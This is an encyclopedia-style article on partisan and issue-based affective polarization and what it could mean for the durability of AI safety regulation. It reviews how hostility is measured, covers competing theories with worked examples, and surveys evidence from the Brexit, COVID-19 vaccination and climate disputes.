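# Partisan polarization over AI regulation and the durability of safety policy

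## The claim and how its parts are measured

Partisan polarization over AI regulation occurs when supporters of rival parties come to hold different positions on how far governments should control artificial intelligence, and they may also come to dislike one another. It matters for AI safety policy, meaning rules intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. These rules help only while governments keep them in force. A rule is durable if it stays in force and officials still apply it after the people who made it have lost power.

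The online forum post *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* states the worry in its plainest form: if one party turned completely against AI safety measures, there would be little hope in the long run of averting the dangers. Behind that worry stands a more general claim about technical disputes, which has five links:

1. Opinions on a technical policy diverge.
2. People on each side begin to see themselves as a group.
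3. The groups grow hostile to each other.
4. The hostility outlasts public attention to the issue.
5. Rules that belong to one side fall when the other side governs.

Each link can fail on its own. People can disagree for years without forming groups. *Divided by the Vote* (Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley, 2020), a study of the aftermath of Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union (Brexit), cites a 2005 survey in which only 15% of people thought of themselves as Eurosceptics, even when offered the label. By September 2017, 37% called themselves Leavers and 38% Remainers.

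Groups can also form without much hostility. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* (Bliuc, Bouguettaya and Felise, 2021), a review of polarization research, notes that in many settings people favor their own group without matching hostility to outsiders. The level of hostility also varies considerably by issue and country. *Polarization in Europe* (2023), a survey by MIDEM, a research center at the Technical University of Dresden, found the least hostility between opinion camps on gender equality and social benefits. Across all the issues surveyed, hostility was much higher in Italy than in any other country and lowest in the Netherlands and Czechia.

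Repeal, the last link, can happen without the earlier ones. A new government can repeal a rule because its donors want it gone or because repeal is part of its economic program, even if ordinary citizens are not hostile to each other. It can also leave a rule in place when the public is bitterly divided, because it lacks the votes and time to repeal it. Public hostility therefore does not prove that rules are fragile.

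### Four terms

Issue polarization means that people's positions on a policy question move toward opposite ends. Affective polarization means that people like their own political group and dislike the opposing one. Most research applies it to parties, and *Conceptualizing affective polarization* gives the dominant definition as the gap between positive feelings toward one's own party and negative feelings toward the others.

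Issue-based affective polarization is the same pattern between the two sides of a single issue, whatever their parties. *Affective polarization around issues* (2025), a handbook chapter by Sara Hobolt and James Tilley, traces it to political identities based on a shared opinion, such as those around Catalan independence, gun ownership and COVID vaccination. In the Brexit study, Hobolt and colleagues count people who share an opinion as an opinion-based group only if they define themselves by it, as they might by a religion or a party. The researchers then look for two further signs, prejudice against the other side and bias in unrelated judgments, such as how well the economy is doing.

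Party alignment is the degree to which the two sides of an issue coincide with the two parties.

A population can have any one of the four without the others. A hypothetical town of 100 voters, 50 in the Harbor Party and 50 in the Hill Party, has to decide whether to add fluoride to its water. Each voter holds a position from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for) and rates groups of people from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Voters always give their own party and their own side a mildly warm 60.

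| The town has only | Positions on fluoride | Who holds them | Rating of the other party | Rating of the other side on fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue polarization | 50 voters at 1, 50 at 9 | Both parties equally | 60 | 60 |
| Affective polarization | All 100 at 5 | Everyone | 15 | There are no sides |
| Issue-based affective polarization | 50 at 4, 50 at 6 | Both parties equally | 60 | 15 |
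| Party alignment | 50 at 4, 50 at 6 | Harbor at 4, Hill at 6 | 60 | 60 |

Real populations mix these conditions, and one mixture is especially hard for researchers to interpret. If every Harbor voter opposes fluoride, every Hill voter supports it and the parties already loathe each other, ratings of "opponents of fluoride" will reflect dislike of the Harbor Party, and researchers can't tell from them whether disagreement over fluoride contributed to the dislike.

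Cross-cutting issues, which divide each party internally, avoid this problem. In January 2018 only 35% of Leavers identified with the Conservatives and 36% of Remainers with Labour, so Hobolt and colleagues could estimate the effect of each identity separately. Brexit identity strongly predicted what people thought of Leavers and Remainers, but party identity hardly did. *Affective Polarization Between Opinion-Based Groups in a Context of Low Partisan Discord* (Schieferdecker, Joly and Faas, 2024) likewise reports hostility between opinion camps over COVID-19 in Germany, where the parties disagreed comparatively little.

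There is also some experimental evidence that positions and hostility move separately. In September 2021, for *The impact of emotions on polarization* (2022), Nguyen, Mayer and Veit asked each of 2,857 Germans to write about a time everyday life had made them angry, a time the pandemic had made them angry, or a neutral or worrying subject. Everyday anger widened the gap between vaccinated people and vaccine refusers on compulsory vaccination by 0.38 points on a scale from −2 to 2, but had no detectable effect on hostility. Anger about the pandemic raised dislike and avoidance of people with other views by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, but left positions largely unchanged. The hostility result is less certain because it came mostly from a subgroup of 313 refusers and the researchers had not predicted that pattern.

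### The feeling thermometer

The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, which asks respondents to rate a person or group in degrees. The best-known version is from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. *What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina 2024) reproduces its wording for political figures. Ratings from 50 to 100 mean that the respondent feels favorable and warm toward the person, and 50 means neither warm nor cold. Ratings from 0 to 50 mean that the respondent does not feel favorable and does not "care too much for that person". A rating below 50 can therefore mean anything from indifference to hatred.

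For a single issue, Herold (2023), in *Polarization in Europe*, lays out the procedure. Researchers define the two opposing camps, ask respondents where they stand, have them rate both camps on the thermometer and take the distance between the two ratings. In its simplest form:

score = rating of own side − rating of the other side

A supporter of fluoride who gives fellow supporters 75 and opponents 35 scores 40. To describe the whole town, researchers average the scores of all its voters, and here a good deal can go missing. Suppose the town has 50 supporters and 50 opponents:

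| Town | Supporters rate own side / other side | Opponents rate own side / other side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hostile | 75 / 35 | 75 / 35 | 40 |
| Only supporters hostile | 85 / 15 | 70 / 60 | 40 |
| Neither side hostile | 95 / 55 | 95 / 55 | 40 |

In the middle row the supporters score 70 and the opponents 10. The opponents like their own side a little better but are not hostile to the supporters. In the bottom row nobody is hostile, and the whole score comes from enthusiasm for one's own side. The average also depends on the size of each camp. If supporters made up 80 of the 100 voters in the one-sided town, its average would rise to 58 without anyone changing a rating. An average score means little unless the researchers also report how each side rates the other.

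Attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination in Europe offer a real example of the one-sided town. For *Asymmetric affective polarization regarding COVID-19 vaccination in six European countries* (2024), Filsinger and Freitag surveyed about 1,000 people in each country in early 2022 and converted their ratings of each side to a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. German supporters of vaccination rated their own side 9.18 and opponents 2.07. German opponents rated their own side 6.73 and supporters 4.43, only slightly below neutral. The same imbalance appeared in all six countries.

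The German figures depend on how the scores were calculated and what the questionnaire asked. Subtracting the averages gives 7.11 for supporters and 2.30 for opponents, but the published scores are 7.17 and 2.95. Filsinger and Freitag took the absolute difference for each person, so a respondent who felt warmer toward the other side also counted as polarized. The larger discrepancy among opponents suggests that some of them did feel that way. The questionnaire also asked about people who do and do not get vaccinated, so some of the coldness may have been a response to conduct that could put others at risk. A survey about opinions on AI rules would not involve such conduct.

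*Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (2023) examined whether the ANES thermometer overstates hostility between the parties, for instance because the survey interviews too many strong partisans or because its political questions put people in a partisan mood. It found that the move to online interviews had moderately inflated the figures, but that the rise in hostility was real.

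Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022) argue in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that vague questions lead respondents to fall back on inaccurate stereotypes of the other party, which makes hostility look more widespread than it is. This problem probably affects ratings of issue camps more than ratings of parties. Someone asked to rate "supporters of AI regulation" may picture a worried parent, a state senator or a protester, and the rating will depend on whom they picture. A feeling thermometer also measures only how negative or positive a feeling is, a limitation that *Beyond Valence* discusses. Fear and contempt can produce the same rating, although a frightened person and a contemptuous one may want quite different things from a government.

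### Other measures

For trait ratings, respondents rate how well certain words describe each side. Hobolt and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 for three flattering words (intelligent, open-minded, honest) and three unflattering ones (selfish, hypocritical, closed-minded). On the flattering words, Remainers gave their own side an average of 3.9 and Leavers 2.4. Trait ratings and thermometer scores overlap but are not interchangeable; in the vaccination study, they correlated at 0.62.

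Social distance questions, which Bliuc and colleagues trace to the sociologist Emory Bogardus in 1947, ask how close people would let a member of the other group come, as a neighbor, friend or in-law. In one 2017 survey, 45% of Leavers said they would be happy for their child to marry a Remainer, and in another a month or two later, 36% did. A single percentage of this kind deserves some caution because results can differ this much between polls.

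A third family of measures tests for discrimination in what people do. In economic games, participants divide money with strangers whose allegiance they know, so favoring one side means that someone gets less money. Choice experiments are cheaper to run. Hobolt and colleagues showed people five pairs of invented candidates for a room in their home, or for the top job at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster. They varied each candidate's age, sex, background, party and Brexit stance independently and at random, so they could estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Labour-supporting Remainers picked a fellow Remainer for the BBC job nearly 60% of the time and a Leaver less than 40%. These choices were hypothetical, but they are harder to dismiss as loose talk than ratings on a feeling thermometer.

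### What can persist

When an issue drops out of the news, four different things may remain, and each needs its own measurement.

Researchers can check whether the difference of opinion remains by asking the policy question again. The group identity remains if people still call themselves Leavers or the equivalent. Only repeated ratings of the other side can show whether the hostility remains. The party alignment remains if a person's party still predicts their position on the issue, even if nobody feels strongly about it any more.

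Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Around three-quarters of British adults held a Brexit identity in every wave of a survey that ran from April 2017 to September 2019. That is good evidence that the identity was stable, but little evidence about hostility, which the same researchers measured only in 2017. Brexit also still dominated British politics in 2019, so the survey does not show whether the identity would outlast the issue. Filsinger and Freitag surveyed each country once, and they leave whether the vaccine divide persists after the issue fades as a question for later research.

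The four can also move in opposite directions. Hobolt and colleagues saw two possible futures for the Brexit camps: the identities might fade, or the parties might reorganize around them. In the second case, fewer people might call themselves Leavers even as the parties drew further apart on Europe, and a survey that tracked only the label would miss the growing division. Alignment threatens a rule's survival most directly of the four, because elections put parties in power. Hostility between camps that cut across both parties would not obviously lead to a rule's repeal.

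AI safety rules are a test case because they are new and neither American party has settled on a position. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as divided between compromise and sweeping regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, found that members of both parties supported mandatory risk frameworks for developers of the most advanced models. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. A month later, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the party's AI policy was still unclear.

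## Theories of how a policy question produces hostile camps

Researchers have offered at least four explanations of how people who disagree about a policy come to dislike each other. In one, taking sides on an issue gives people a new group to belong to. In another, people dislike those whose views are far from their own. In a third, dislike between parties comes first, and leaders carry it over to new issues. The last is a mathematical model in which people choose a position partly to be unlike their opponents. The explanations differ most on what happens when the public, the media and politicians stop paying attention to the issue.

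### Identities that form around an issue

Social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, holds that people draw pride and self-esteem from the groups they belong to. As Hobolt and colleagues summarize it, people sort themselves and others into "us" and "them", adopt their group's identity, and then compare the groups in a way that favors their own. This often breeds antagonism, which strengthens their attachment to the group. Grey (2026), in *Book review*, recalls that participants in Tajfel's experiments took on tribe-like identities even when the issues dividing them were arbitrary and trivial.

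If almost any division can produce groups, it is puzzling that most policy disputes don't. Many people have views on income tax, but few see themselves as part of an income-tax camp. *Affective polarization around issues* explains this with three conditions for a dispute to produce groups: contestation, expression and alignment.

Hobolt explains in LSE's *How Brexit remade Britain's political identities* (2026) that contestation combines high salience with deep division. Tastes in food divide people but lack salience because hardly anyone cares about them, while a very harsh law might get everyone's attention without dividing the public because few people would support it. Scottish independence met both conditions. The Loop's *Divided by sovereignty claims* describes it as a demand that a minority had pressed for many years, until a referendum in 2014 produced a close result. An issue can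 become contested even if the public didn't care about it beforehand. Only about 2% of people named the European Union as the country's top issue when the British government called the Brexit referendum.

Expression means that people commit themselves to a side by saying or doing something. Voting is an especially effective way to do this because it forces a choice, and anyone who later changes sides has to admit they were wrong. Marches and petitions let people renew the commitment. People can also commit themselves without voting. Adults eligible for a COVID vaccine had to take it or go without. Gun owners also act on their side of an argument. A 2019 study that Hobolt and colleagues cite found that gun ownership is a distinct social identity that shapes political action.

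Alignment concerns whether an issue divides people along party lines. Hobolt says parties usually absorb a salient issue into their existing conflict, as they did with abortion in the United States. Turkenburg and van Erkel (2025), in *Ideology and affective polarization*, point out that Americans often know where the parties stand on abortion, so someone who hears that a stranger is pro-life may assume the stranger is a Republican. When an issue splits the parties internally, voters can't infer a person's party from their position, and the camps can become identities of their own. Brexit split the Conservatives in this way, with a Conservative prime minister arguing for remaining in the EU while other senior Conservatives led the case for leaving.

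Grey objects that the first condition is circular, because groups must already exist to be in strong conflict, so that conflict cannot explain how they arose. The objection works against the chapter's wording, which counts existing conflict between groups as part of contestation. It is weaker against Hobolt's definition in the interview, because pollsters can measure how much attention an issue gets, and how evenly opinion divides, before any groups exist. Grey also complains that the theory gives too little weight to what people are arguing about. Two camps may go through the same psychological process and still have quite different reasons for caring.

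An issue identity should survive a fall in salience. People who have taken a side go on interpreting events in its favor, and their friends and relatives often share their view, whether or not the issue is in the news. Most Britons still held a Brexit identity in 2025, but Hobolt told LSE that this surprised her, and that she would have expected people to lose interest once COVID had pushed Brexit off the agenda. Leavers and Remainers had no leaders or regular elections to renew their identities, as parties do. The theory can explain why an issue identity lasts, but it can't predict how long it will last.

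### Distance between positions

In the simpler policy-distance account, people feel threatened by those with opposing views, or despise them for those views, and the feeling grows with the size of the disagreement. Turkenburg and van Erkel report a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where people feel warmly toward supporters of their own party, neutral toward supporters of nearby parties and colder as the distance increases. Studies in Belgium, Finland, Spain and Sweden found similar patterns.

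Ginzburg (2025), in *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization*, turned the idea into a formal model with salience in it. Each voter's overall political position, x, is a weighted average of positions on two issues:

x = (1 − α)c + αd

Here d is the voter's position on a divisive issue, and c is the voter's position on an issue where views are close together. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the salience of the divisive issue. A boundary x\* divides voters into two groups. A voter's animosity toward the other group is g(|x − m|), where m is the other group's average position and g is any function that increases with distance. Affective polarization is the average animosity across voters.

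Ginzburg measures the spread of positions around the boundary with an index:

P = A / (x\* − min) − B / (max − x\*) + 1

A and B are areas under the curve that shows the share of voters at or below each position. A is the area to the left of x\*, and B is the area to the right. The index is 0 if every voter is at the boundary and 1 if every voter is at one end of the scale or the other. When the boundary is at the midpoint, the index equals the voters' average distance from it divided by the largest possible distance.

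In the invented town from the previous section, suppose that 25 of the 100 voters stand at each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 on fluoride, and that all of them stand at 5 on road repairs. The boundary is 5, and a voter's animosity equals their distance from the other group's average. While fluoride dominates local politics, α is 0.8. A voter at 1 on fluoride then has an overall position of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The other group stands at 6.6 and 8.2, which average 7.4, so this voter's animosity is 5.6. Later the town loses interest in fluoride, and α falls to 0.2.

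| Position on fluoride | Overall position, α = 0.8 | Animosity | Overall position, α = 0.2 | Animosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Town average | | 4.8 | | 1.2 |
| Index P | 0.48 | | 0.12 | |

Average animosity has dropped by three-quarters, even though nobody has changed their mind about fluoride. Ginzburg proves the general result in two steps. First, if views on the other issue are close enough together, raising α increases polarization around some boundary. Second, greater polarization around the boundary between the groups raises average animosity for any increasing function g.

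The size of the drop depends on g. If every voter also felt 3 points of dislike for the other group regardless of policy, average animosity would fall only from 7.8 to 4.2. The result depends even more on voters nearly agreeing about the other issue. If the town's attention moved from fluoride to a question on which the same two groups stood at 0 and 10, average animosity would rise from 6.8 to 9.2. In a country where the parties disagree about most things, people may stop arguing about one issue and dislike each other just as much over the next.

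In the model, animosity also depends only on people's current positions, so it must fade as fast as attention does. Ginzburg assumes this without testing it. He applies the index to American surveys from 2004 to 2020, but only to how respondents placed themselves on political scales, and he doesn't compare the results with measures of hostility.

Accounts based on distance also have difficulty explaining why, as Turkenburg and van Erkel note, hostility between parties has grown in many countries where citizens' own positions have not become more extreme. One explanation they suggest is that people react to the distance they imagine. In one American study, respondents believed that 78% of the other party's supporters held extreme positions, when the true figure was 39%. If imagined distance drives hostility, the hostility could outlast news coverage of an issue, because people who stop following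 the issue may never learn that their opponents were more moderate than they thought.

### Parties first

In the party-first account, partisans already dislike each other, and a new issue gives them something else to disagree about. Fiorina quotes two of its best-known statements. Shanto Iyengar and coauthors hold that affective polarization is "largely distinct from the ideological divide". Lilliana Mason argues that people whose party matches their other social identities will be biased against friends and neighbors in the other party, whatever their views on political issues. Turkenburg and van Erkel explain that, on this view, party identity has become more powerful because each party's supporters have grown more alike in race, religion and where they live, so knowing which party someone supports is enough to provoke dislike.

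A technical question becomes partisan when a party leader takes a position on it. Supporters treat this party cue as a sign of what people like them think. *The evolving study of political polarization* reports experiments in which people often followed such cues whether the argument was weak or strong. The same cue can turn the other party's supporters against the position. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) describes how people may adopt a position simply to oppose the other party, so that even wearing a mask becomes partisan.

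*Putting the affect into affective polarisation* describes a field experiment that provides evidence that party membership can change behavior. Citizens received letters telling them they had to register with a party to vote in a coming presidential primary. Those who came to identify with a party as a result began to vote more like its other supporters. The review also describes a rival view, that partisanship is a running tally of how well a party has performed and how close its policies are to one's own. If that is right, dislike of the other party is partly policy disagreement, and the party-first account partly overlaps with the policy-distance account.

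Fiorina doubts that the hostility is as deep as its theorists claim. He argues that social identity theory implies people should be more attached to their own group than hostile to the other. But in American surveys, people rate their own party about the same as they did in the 1980s, and the gap has grown because they rate the other party lower. Three-quarters of Americans called themselves Democrats or Republicans in the mid-twentieth century, but fewer than 60% do now, which is odd if party has become people's dominant identity. He also cites a survey by Eitan Hersh in the northeastern United States, which found that 32% of Democrats would be upset if their child married a Republican, and 19% of Republicans would be upset if their child married a Democrat. Among fans of rival baseball teams, between 17% and 20% would object to their child marrying a fan of the other team. Hersh concluded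 that many respondents did not seriously mean their answers.

These objections weaken the claim about hatred more than the claim about cues. A voter with no opinion on the liability of AI developers, for example, may adopt their party's position to save time, without hating anyone.

If the issue drops out of the news, hostility between the parties should not change, since the issue did not cause it. Supporters should also keep roughly the opinions they took from their leaders, because nobody is giving them a reason to reconsider. Those opinions could still change quickly if a leader switched sides.

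### Choosing a position to be unlike the other side

Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025), in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, modeled what happens when people copy their own party and do the opposite of the other one. Everyone belongs to a red or a blue party and faces a choice between two options, such as wearing a mask or not. The model has five parameters:

- α, in-group love, is how strongly people copy their own party. It has nothing to do with Ginzburg's α.
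- β, out-group hate, is how strongly they do the opposite of the other party.
- δ, inertia, is how hard the combined push must be before someone changes.
- r is the share of the population that is red.
- ρ, homophily, is how much people see of their own party relative to the other. At 0.5 they see both in proportion to their size.

At each step the model picks one person at random, who looks at the choices of their contacts. The push toward wearing a mask is

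α × (own-party contacts with masks − own-party contacts without) − β × (other-party contacts with masks − other-party contacts without)

where each number is a share of all the person's contacts. The person puts on a mask if the push is above δ, takes it off if the push is below −δ, and otherwise does nothing.

A blue voter might have ten contacts, six blue and four red, with four of the blue contacts and all of the red ones wearing masks. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.7, the push toward wearing a mask is 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.2) − 0.7 × (0.4 − 0) = −0.12. Unless inertia is at least 0.12, the voter goes without a mask, even though eight of the ten contacts wear one.

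Nettasinghe and colleagues then worked out where a whole population ends up if there is no inertia, everyone can see everyone else, and one option starts out equally popular in both parties. The result depends on the ratio of love to hate and on S, the size of the larger party divided by that of the smaller.

| Outcome | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | S is below α/β | Both parties adopt whichever option was more popular at the start |
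| Partisan polarization | S is above both α/β and β/α | The larger party adopts the popular option and the smaller party the other |
| Nonpartisan polarization | S is below β/α | Each party splits in half, but a small disturbance turns this into a party-line split |

Consensus therefore requires more love than hate. When the parties are nearly equal in size, as in the United States, S is close to 1 and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether love or hate is stronger. Nettasinghe and colleagues cite research that found that hate overtook love there in 2012.

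Contact between the parties can increase polarization. With α at 0.8, β at 0.7 and a red majority of 65%, the ratio of love to hate is 1.14, which is below S (1.86), so the population splits by party. If people see mostly their own side (ρ = 0.7), the effective ratio rises to 2.67, above S, and the population reaches consensus. News that focuses on what the other party is doing has the same effect as extra contact, and it can turn a falsely perceived partisan division into a real one.

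Early agreement doesn't guarantee consensus. In one modeled case, 90% of the blue party and 60% of the red party initially favor the same option, and love for one's own party is stronger than hate for the other. The red majority still ends up abandoning the option because it is so popular with the blues.

Nettasinghe and colleagues also ran the model on real friendship networks from two social media services, Facebook and Brightkite, and the results closely matched the theory. But the researchers assigned users to parties at random and simulated their choices, so the match shows that the mathematics works on networks of a realistic shape but is not evidence that people behave this way.

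Love and hate are constants in the model, and salience does not appear in it, so it can't show whether hostility fades. It does imply that a party-line split created by hostility can continue without it. Once every blue voter wears a mask and no red voter does, copying one's own party and opposing the other push a voter in the same direction. With two equal parties and the values above, the push on a blue voter is 0.75. If hate fell to zero, the push would still be 0.40, and nobody would switch.

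### What the theories predict

More than one of these theories may be right. Turkenburg and van Erkel conclude that policy differences explain part of the hostility between political groups, and that hostility may also push people toward more extreme positions. The theories still lead to different predictions about AI. If people came to identify with others on their side of the AI debate, supporters of regulation in both parties would come to like each other more and opponents in their own party less. If policy distance were the cause, ratings of the two sides should change with the amount of attention AI receives. If one party's supporters suddenly changed their opinion just after their leader had spoken, that would favor the party-first account. The model of Nettasinghe and colleagues would gain support if people abandoned a position on learning that the other party held it, before their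 own leaders had said anything.

Party alignment has opposite effects in two of the theories. Clear and opposing party cues make a separate identity around AI less likely, but in the party-first account a partisan divide depends on those cues.

| Theory | Which comes first | What happens when attention fades | What to expect for a new issue such as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue identity | Disagreement, then a shared identity, then hostility | Identity and hostility can persist, for an unknown time | Hostile camps only if the public divides deeply, people have to take sides openly and the parties stay internally split |
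| Policy distance | Disagreement | Hostility over the issue fades, unless an equally divisive issue replaces it or people misjudge their opponents | Hostility rises and falls with the attention AI receives |
| Party first | Hostility between parties | Party hostility continues, and opinions stay where leaders left them | Little division until leaders take opposing positions, then a rapid split by party |
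| Out-group animosity (Nettasinghe and colleagues) | Hostility between parties | Hostility is fixed by assumption, but a complete party split would survive without it | Early agreement can turn into a party split, especially if news coverage stresses what the other party wants |

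## Surveys of people on opposite sides of one issue

The dispute over COVID-19 vaccines was an unusually good test of whether disagreement about a technical matter makes ordinary people hostile to each other. The issue dominated the news, and several governments made each person's choice visible by barring unvaccinated people from restaurants and public events. If vaccination did not produce hostility, a drier subject would be unlikely to.

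### Vaccination

Filsinger and Freitag made the widest comparison. Between January 25 and March 8, 2022, they surveyed 6,379 people in six countries. The average ratings, from 0 (cold) to 10 (warm), were:

| Country | Supporters rate supporters / opponents | Opponents rate opponents / supporters |
|---|---|---|
| France | 8.90 / 2.46 | 6.55 / 4.86 |
| Germany | 9.18 / 2.07 | 6.73 / 4.43 |
| Italy | 8.96 / 2.27 | 6.77 / 4.17 |
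| Spain | 8.93 / 1.76 | 5.78 / 4.79 |
| Switzerland | 8.93 / 2.73 | 6.85 / 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 9.05 / 2.32 | 5.96 / 4.47 |

Opponents of vaccination were only slightly cool toward supporters, and in Spain and the United Kingdom they weren't especially warm toward each other either. Trait ratings showed a similar pattern. On a 1-to-5 scale of selfishness and narrow-mindedness, supporters rated opponents between 3.83 and 4.10, depending on the country, while opponents rated supporters between 2.63 and 3.33. The two groups differed less in their ratings of positive traits, which were willingness to compromise and critical thinking. In France, for example, supporters rated opponents 2.78 on these traits, and opponents rated their own group 2.80.

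Filsinger and Freitag think supporters saw vaccination as a social contract and regarded people who refused it as free riders who put others at risk. Opponents were instead at odds with the government, which they trusted significantly less than supporters did in all six countries.

In *Polarization in the COVID‐19 pandemic*, Willemsen, Serafini and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in the United States, where vaccination was also tied to party politics. In August 2022 they recruited 259 vaccinated and 244 unvaccinated people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), participants rated twelve statements expressing anger, contempt or disgust, first about people who had made the other choice and then about the government.

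| Participants | Hate toward people with the other vaccination status | Hate toward the government |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| Unvaccinated | 0.60 | 1.93 |

The unvaccinated directed their hate mainly at the government, but the vaccinated hated the government nearly as much. Vaccination status accounted for only 2% of the variation in hate toward the government, against 33% of the variation in hate toward the other group. All four averages are below 2, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant leaned toward rejecting the hateful statements. The vaccinated were considerably more liberal than the unvaccinated, but both differences in hate remained when Willemsen and colleagues adjusted for political orientation, age and gender.

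People can give a cold rating without thinking of themselves as a camp. Filsinger and Freitag sorted respondents by their opinion of the vaccines, without asking whether they felt part of a group. For *Divided by the jab*, Wagner and Eberl (2024) put that question to 1,524 people in a panel survey in January 2022, weeks after the Austrian government had announced a general vaccine mandate. Respondents could say they belonged to the group of vaccination supporters, the group of opponents, or neither. Wagner and Eberl then asked those who said "neither" whether they felt closer to one of the two.

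65% identified with supporters, 17% with opponents and 18% with neither. By comparison, 30% of Austrians identified with no party when a 2017 election survey asked the equivalent question. The identity was also distinct from vaccination status, since 39% of those who identified with the opponents had received at least one dose.

Each group thought its own members more intelligent and honest, and less selfish and unpatriotic. On a 0-to-1 scale of intelligence, the pro-vaccination group rated its own side 0.5 higher than the other, and the anti-vaccination group rated its own side 0.35 higher. These gaps are much closer in size than those in the thermometer ratings from the six countries. The measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it makes sense that vaccine opponents look more hostile when researchers count only people who feel they belong to a side and exclude those who merely doubt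 a vaccine.

These identities hardly weakened over the next four months, although public debate about vaccination was subsiding. By May 2022, 87% of people who had identified with supporters and 81% of those who had identified with opponents still did. Almost 40% of people who had belonged to neither group in January had joined one. However, four months is a short time, and the Austrian mandate was formally in force for most of it.

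*The Association Between Vaccination Status Identification and Societal Polarization* (Henkel, Sprengholz and colleagues, 2022) measured favoritism with money at stake, unlike surveys that ask only for ratings or stereotypes. In December 2021, the researchers asked 3,267 vaccinated and 2,038 unvaccinated people in Germany and Austria to divide 100 euros between themselves and a vaccinated person, and to do the same with an unvaccinated person. Vaccinated participants gave an average of 48.06 euros to someone vaccinated and 29.66 euros to someone unvaccinated. Unvaccinated participants gave 45.93 euros to their own side and 38.56 euros to the other. Vaccinated participants therefore favored their own side by 18.40 euros and unvaccinated participants by 7.37 euros, a modest difference of 0.41 standard deviations. The stakes were small because the researchers paid out only one randomly drawn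 decision.

Henkel and colleagues also measured how strongly people identified with being vaccinated or unvaccinated, with five statements rated from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.74 for the vaccinated and 4.36 for the unvaccinated. In both groups, people who identified more strongly with their vaccination status favored their own side more in the money games. Part of that link may be built into the measure, since one of the five statements was about feeling more connected to someone after learning that they had made the same choice.

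Among unvaccinated people who intended in December to demonstrate or sign a petition against a mandate, those who identified strongly with being unvaccinated were somewhat more likely to have done so by February. The sample was not representative of either country, because the researchers had dropped the usual quotas to find enough unvaccinated people.

### Hostility where the parties agreed

Some of this hostility could have come from party politics in Austria, where the radical-right Freedom Party and a new party called MFG both campaigned against the vaccination drive. But the camps didn't coincide with the parties. Wagner and Eberl found that 59% of Freedom Party and MFG voters identified with the opponents of vaccination, and 86% of the other parties' voters identified with its supporters.

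Germany is a better test of whether hostility depends on party conflict, because all the established parties there supported some restrictions on freedom in order to contain the pandemic. Schieferdecker and colleagues used a representative online panel to look for hostility between supporters and opponents of the containment policies. A majority of the supporters and a minority of the opponents showed signs of it. The hostility was stable over time and did not follow party or social divisions.

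This fits poorly with the party-first theory, which predicts little division until leaders take opposing positions. It doesn't refute the theory, because parties that all accept some restrictions can still disagree about how strict they should be, and protest movements can also give cues. But if the German finding is right, agreement among the main parties on AI rules would not be enough to stop citizens from forming hostile camps over them.

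### Climate and six other issues

In the fall of 2022, MIDEM and the polling company YouGov surveyed 20,449 people in ten European Union countries to compare seven issues. Climate change and immigration had the highest average scores, at 4.5 out of 10, and social benefits had the lowest, at 3.7. The war in Ukraine, pandemic measures, policy toward sexual minorities and gender equality fell in between. This narrow range suggests that a good part of each score reflects a general coolness toward people who disagree, whatever the issue.

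On climate, people who wanted stronger policies were more hostile, averaging 5.5 against 4.2 for those who thought existing policies went too far. On pandemic measures, the two camps were almost equally polarized, unlike the vaccination camps in early 2022. This may be partly because MIDEM asked about people's views on restricting freedom rather than about people who had refused a vaccine. Timing may also have mattered, since many governments had already lifted their restrictions by the fall. Wording alone probably can't explain the difference, because Schieferdecker and colleagues also asked about containment policies and found more hostility among supporters.

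A preprint, *Heated Opinions. Issue-Based Affective Polarization over Climate Change*, reports an even more lopsided pattern in France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland. Citizens who put climate protection first were warm toward each other and cold toward those who put economic prosperity first. Those who put prosperity first showed little hostility in return and in some cases rated the climate camp above their own. Such a result would not show up with MIDEM's method, which, like that of the six-country vaccination study, ignored which side a respondent rated higher.

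The way researchers describe the two sides may affect the results as much as the country does. Huddart Kennedy, Silva and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,503 people about supporters and opponents of decarbonization, the move away from fossil fuels, in *Conceptualizing Affective Climate Polarization*. The two groups disliked each other. Supporters seemed frustrated that opponents resisted climate policy, and opponents that they were judged morally for their views. Someone who merely ranks economic growth above climate protection has less reason to feel judged than someone who rejects decarbonization outright.

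Dametto, Hechler and von Scheve (2026), in *Emotionally aligned and structurally sorted*, looked more closely at what lies behind such averages. Before the German federal election of 2021 they surveyed 2,477 people concerned about climate change and 3,177 concerned about asylum policy. They asked for positive and negative feelings toward supporters and opponents of progressive policies, and also how far respondents felt the same emotions as each side. A statistical procedure then grouped people who had answered alike. It produced six clusters:

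- Two polarized clusters, one progressive and one conservative, felt close to their own side and unlike the other.
- One cluster of "resenters" had mostly negative feelings and shared neither side's emotions.
- Three clusters rated the sides differently but did not identify emotionally with either.

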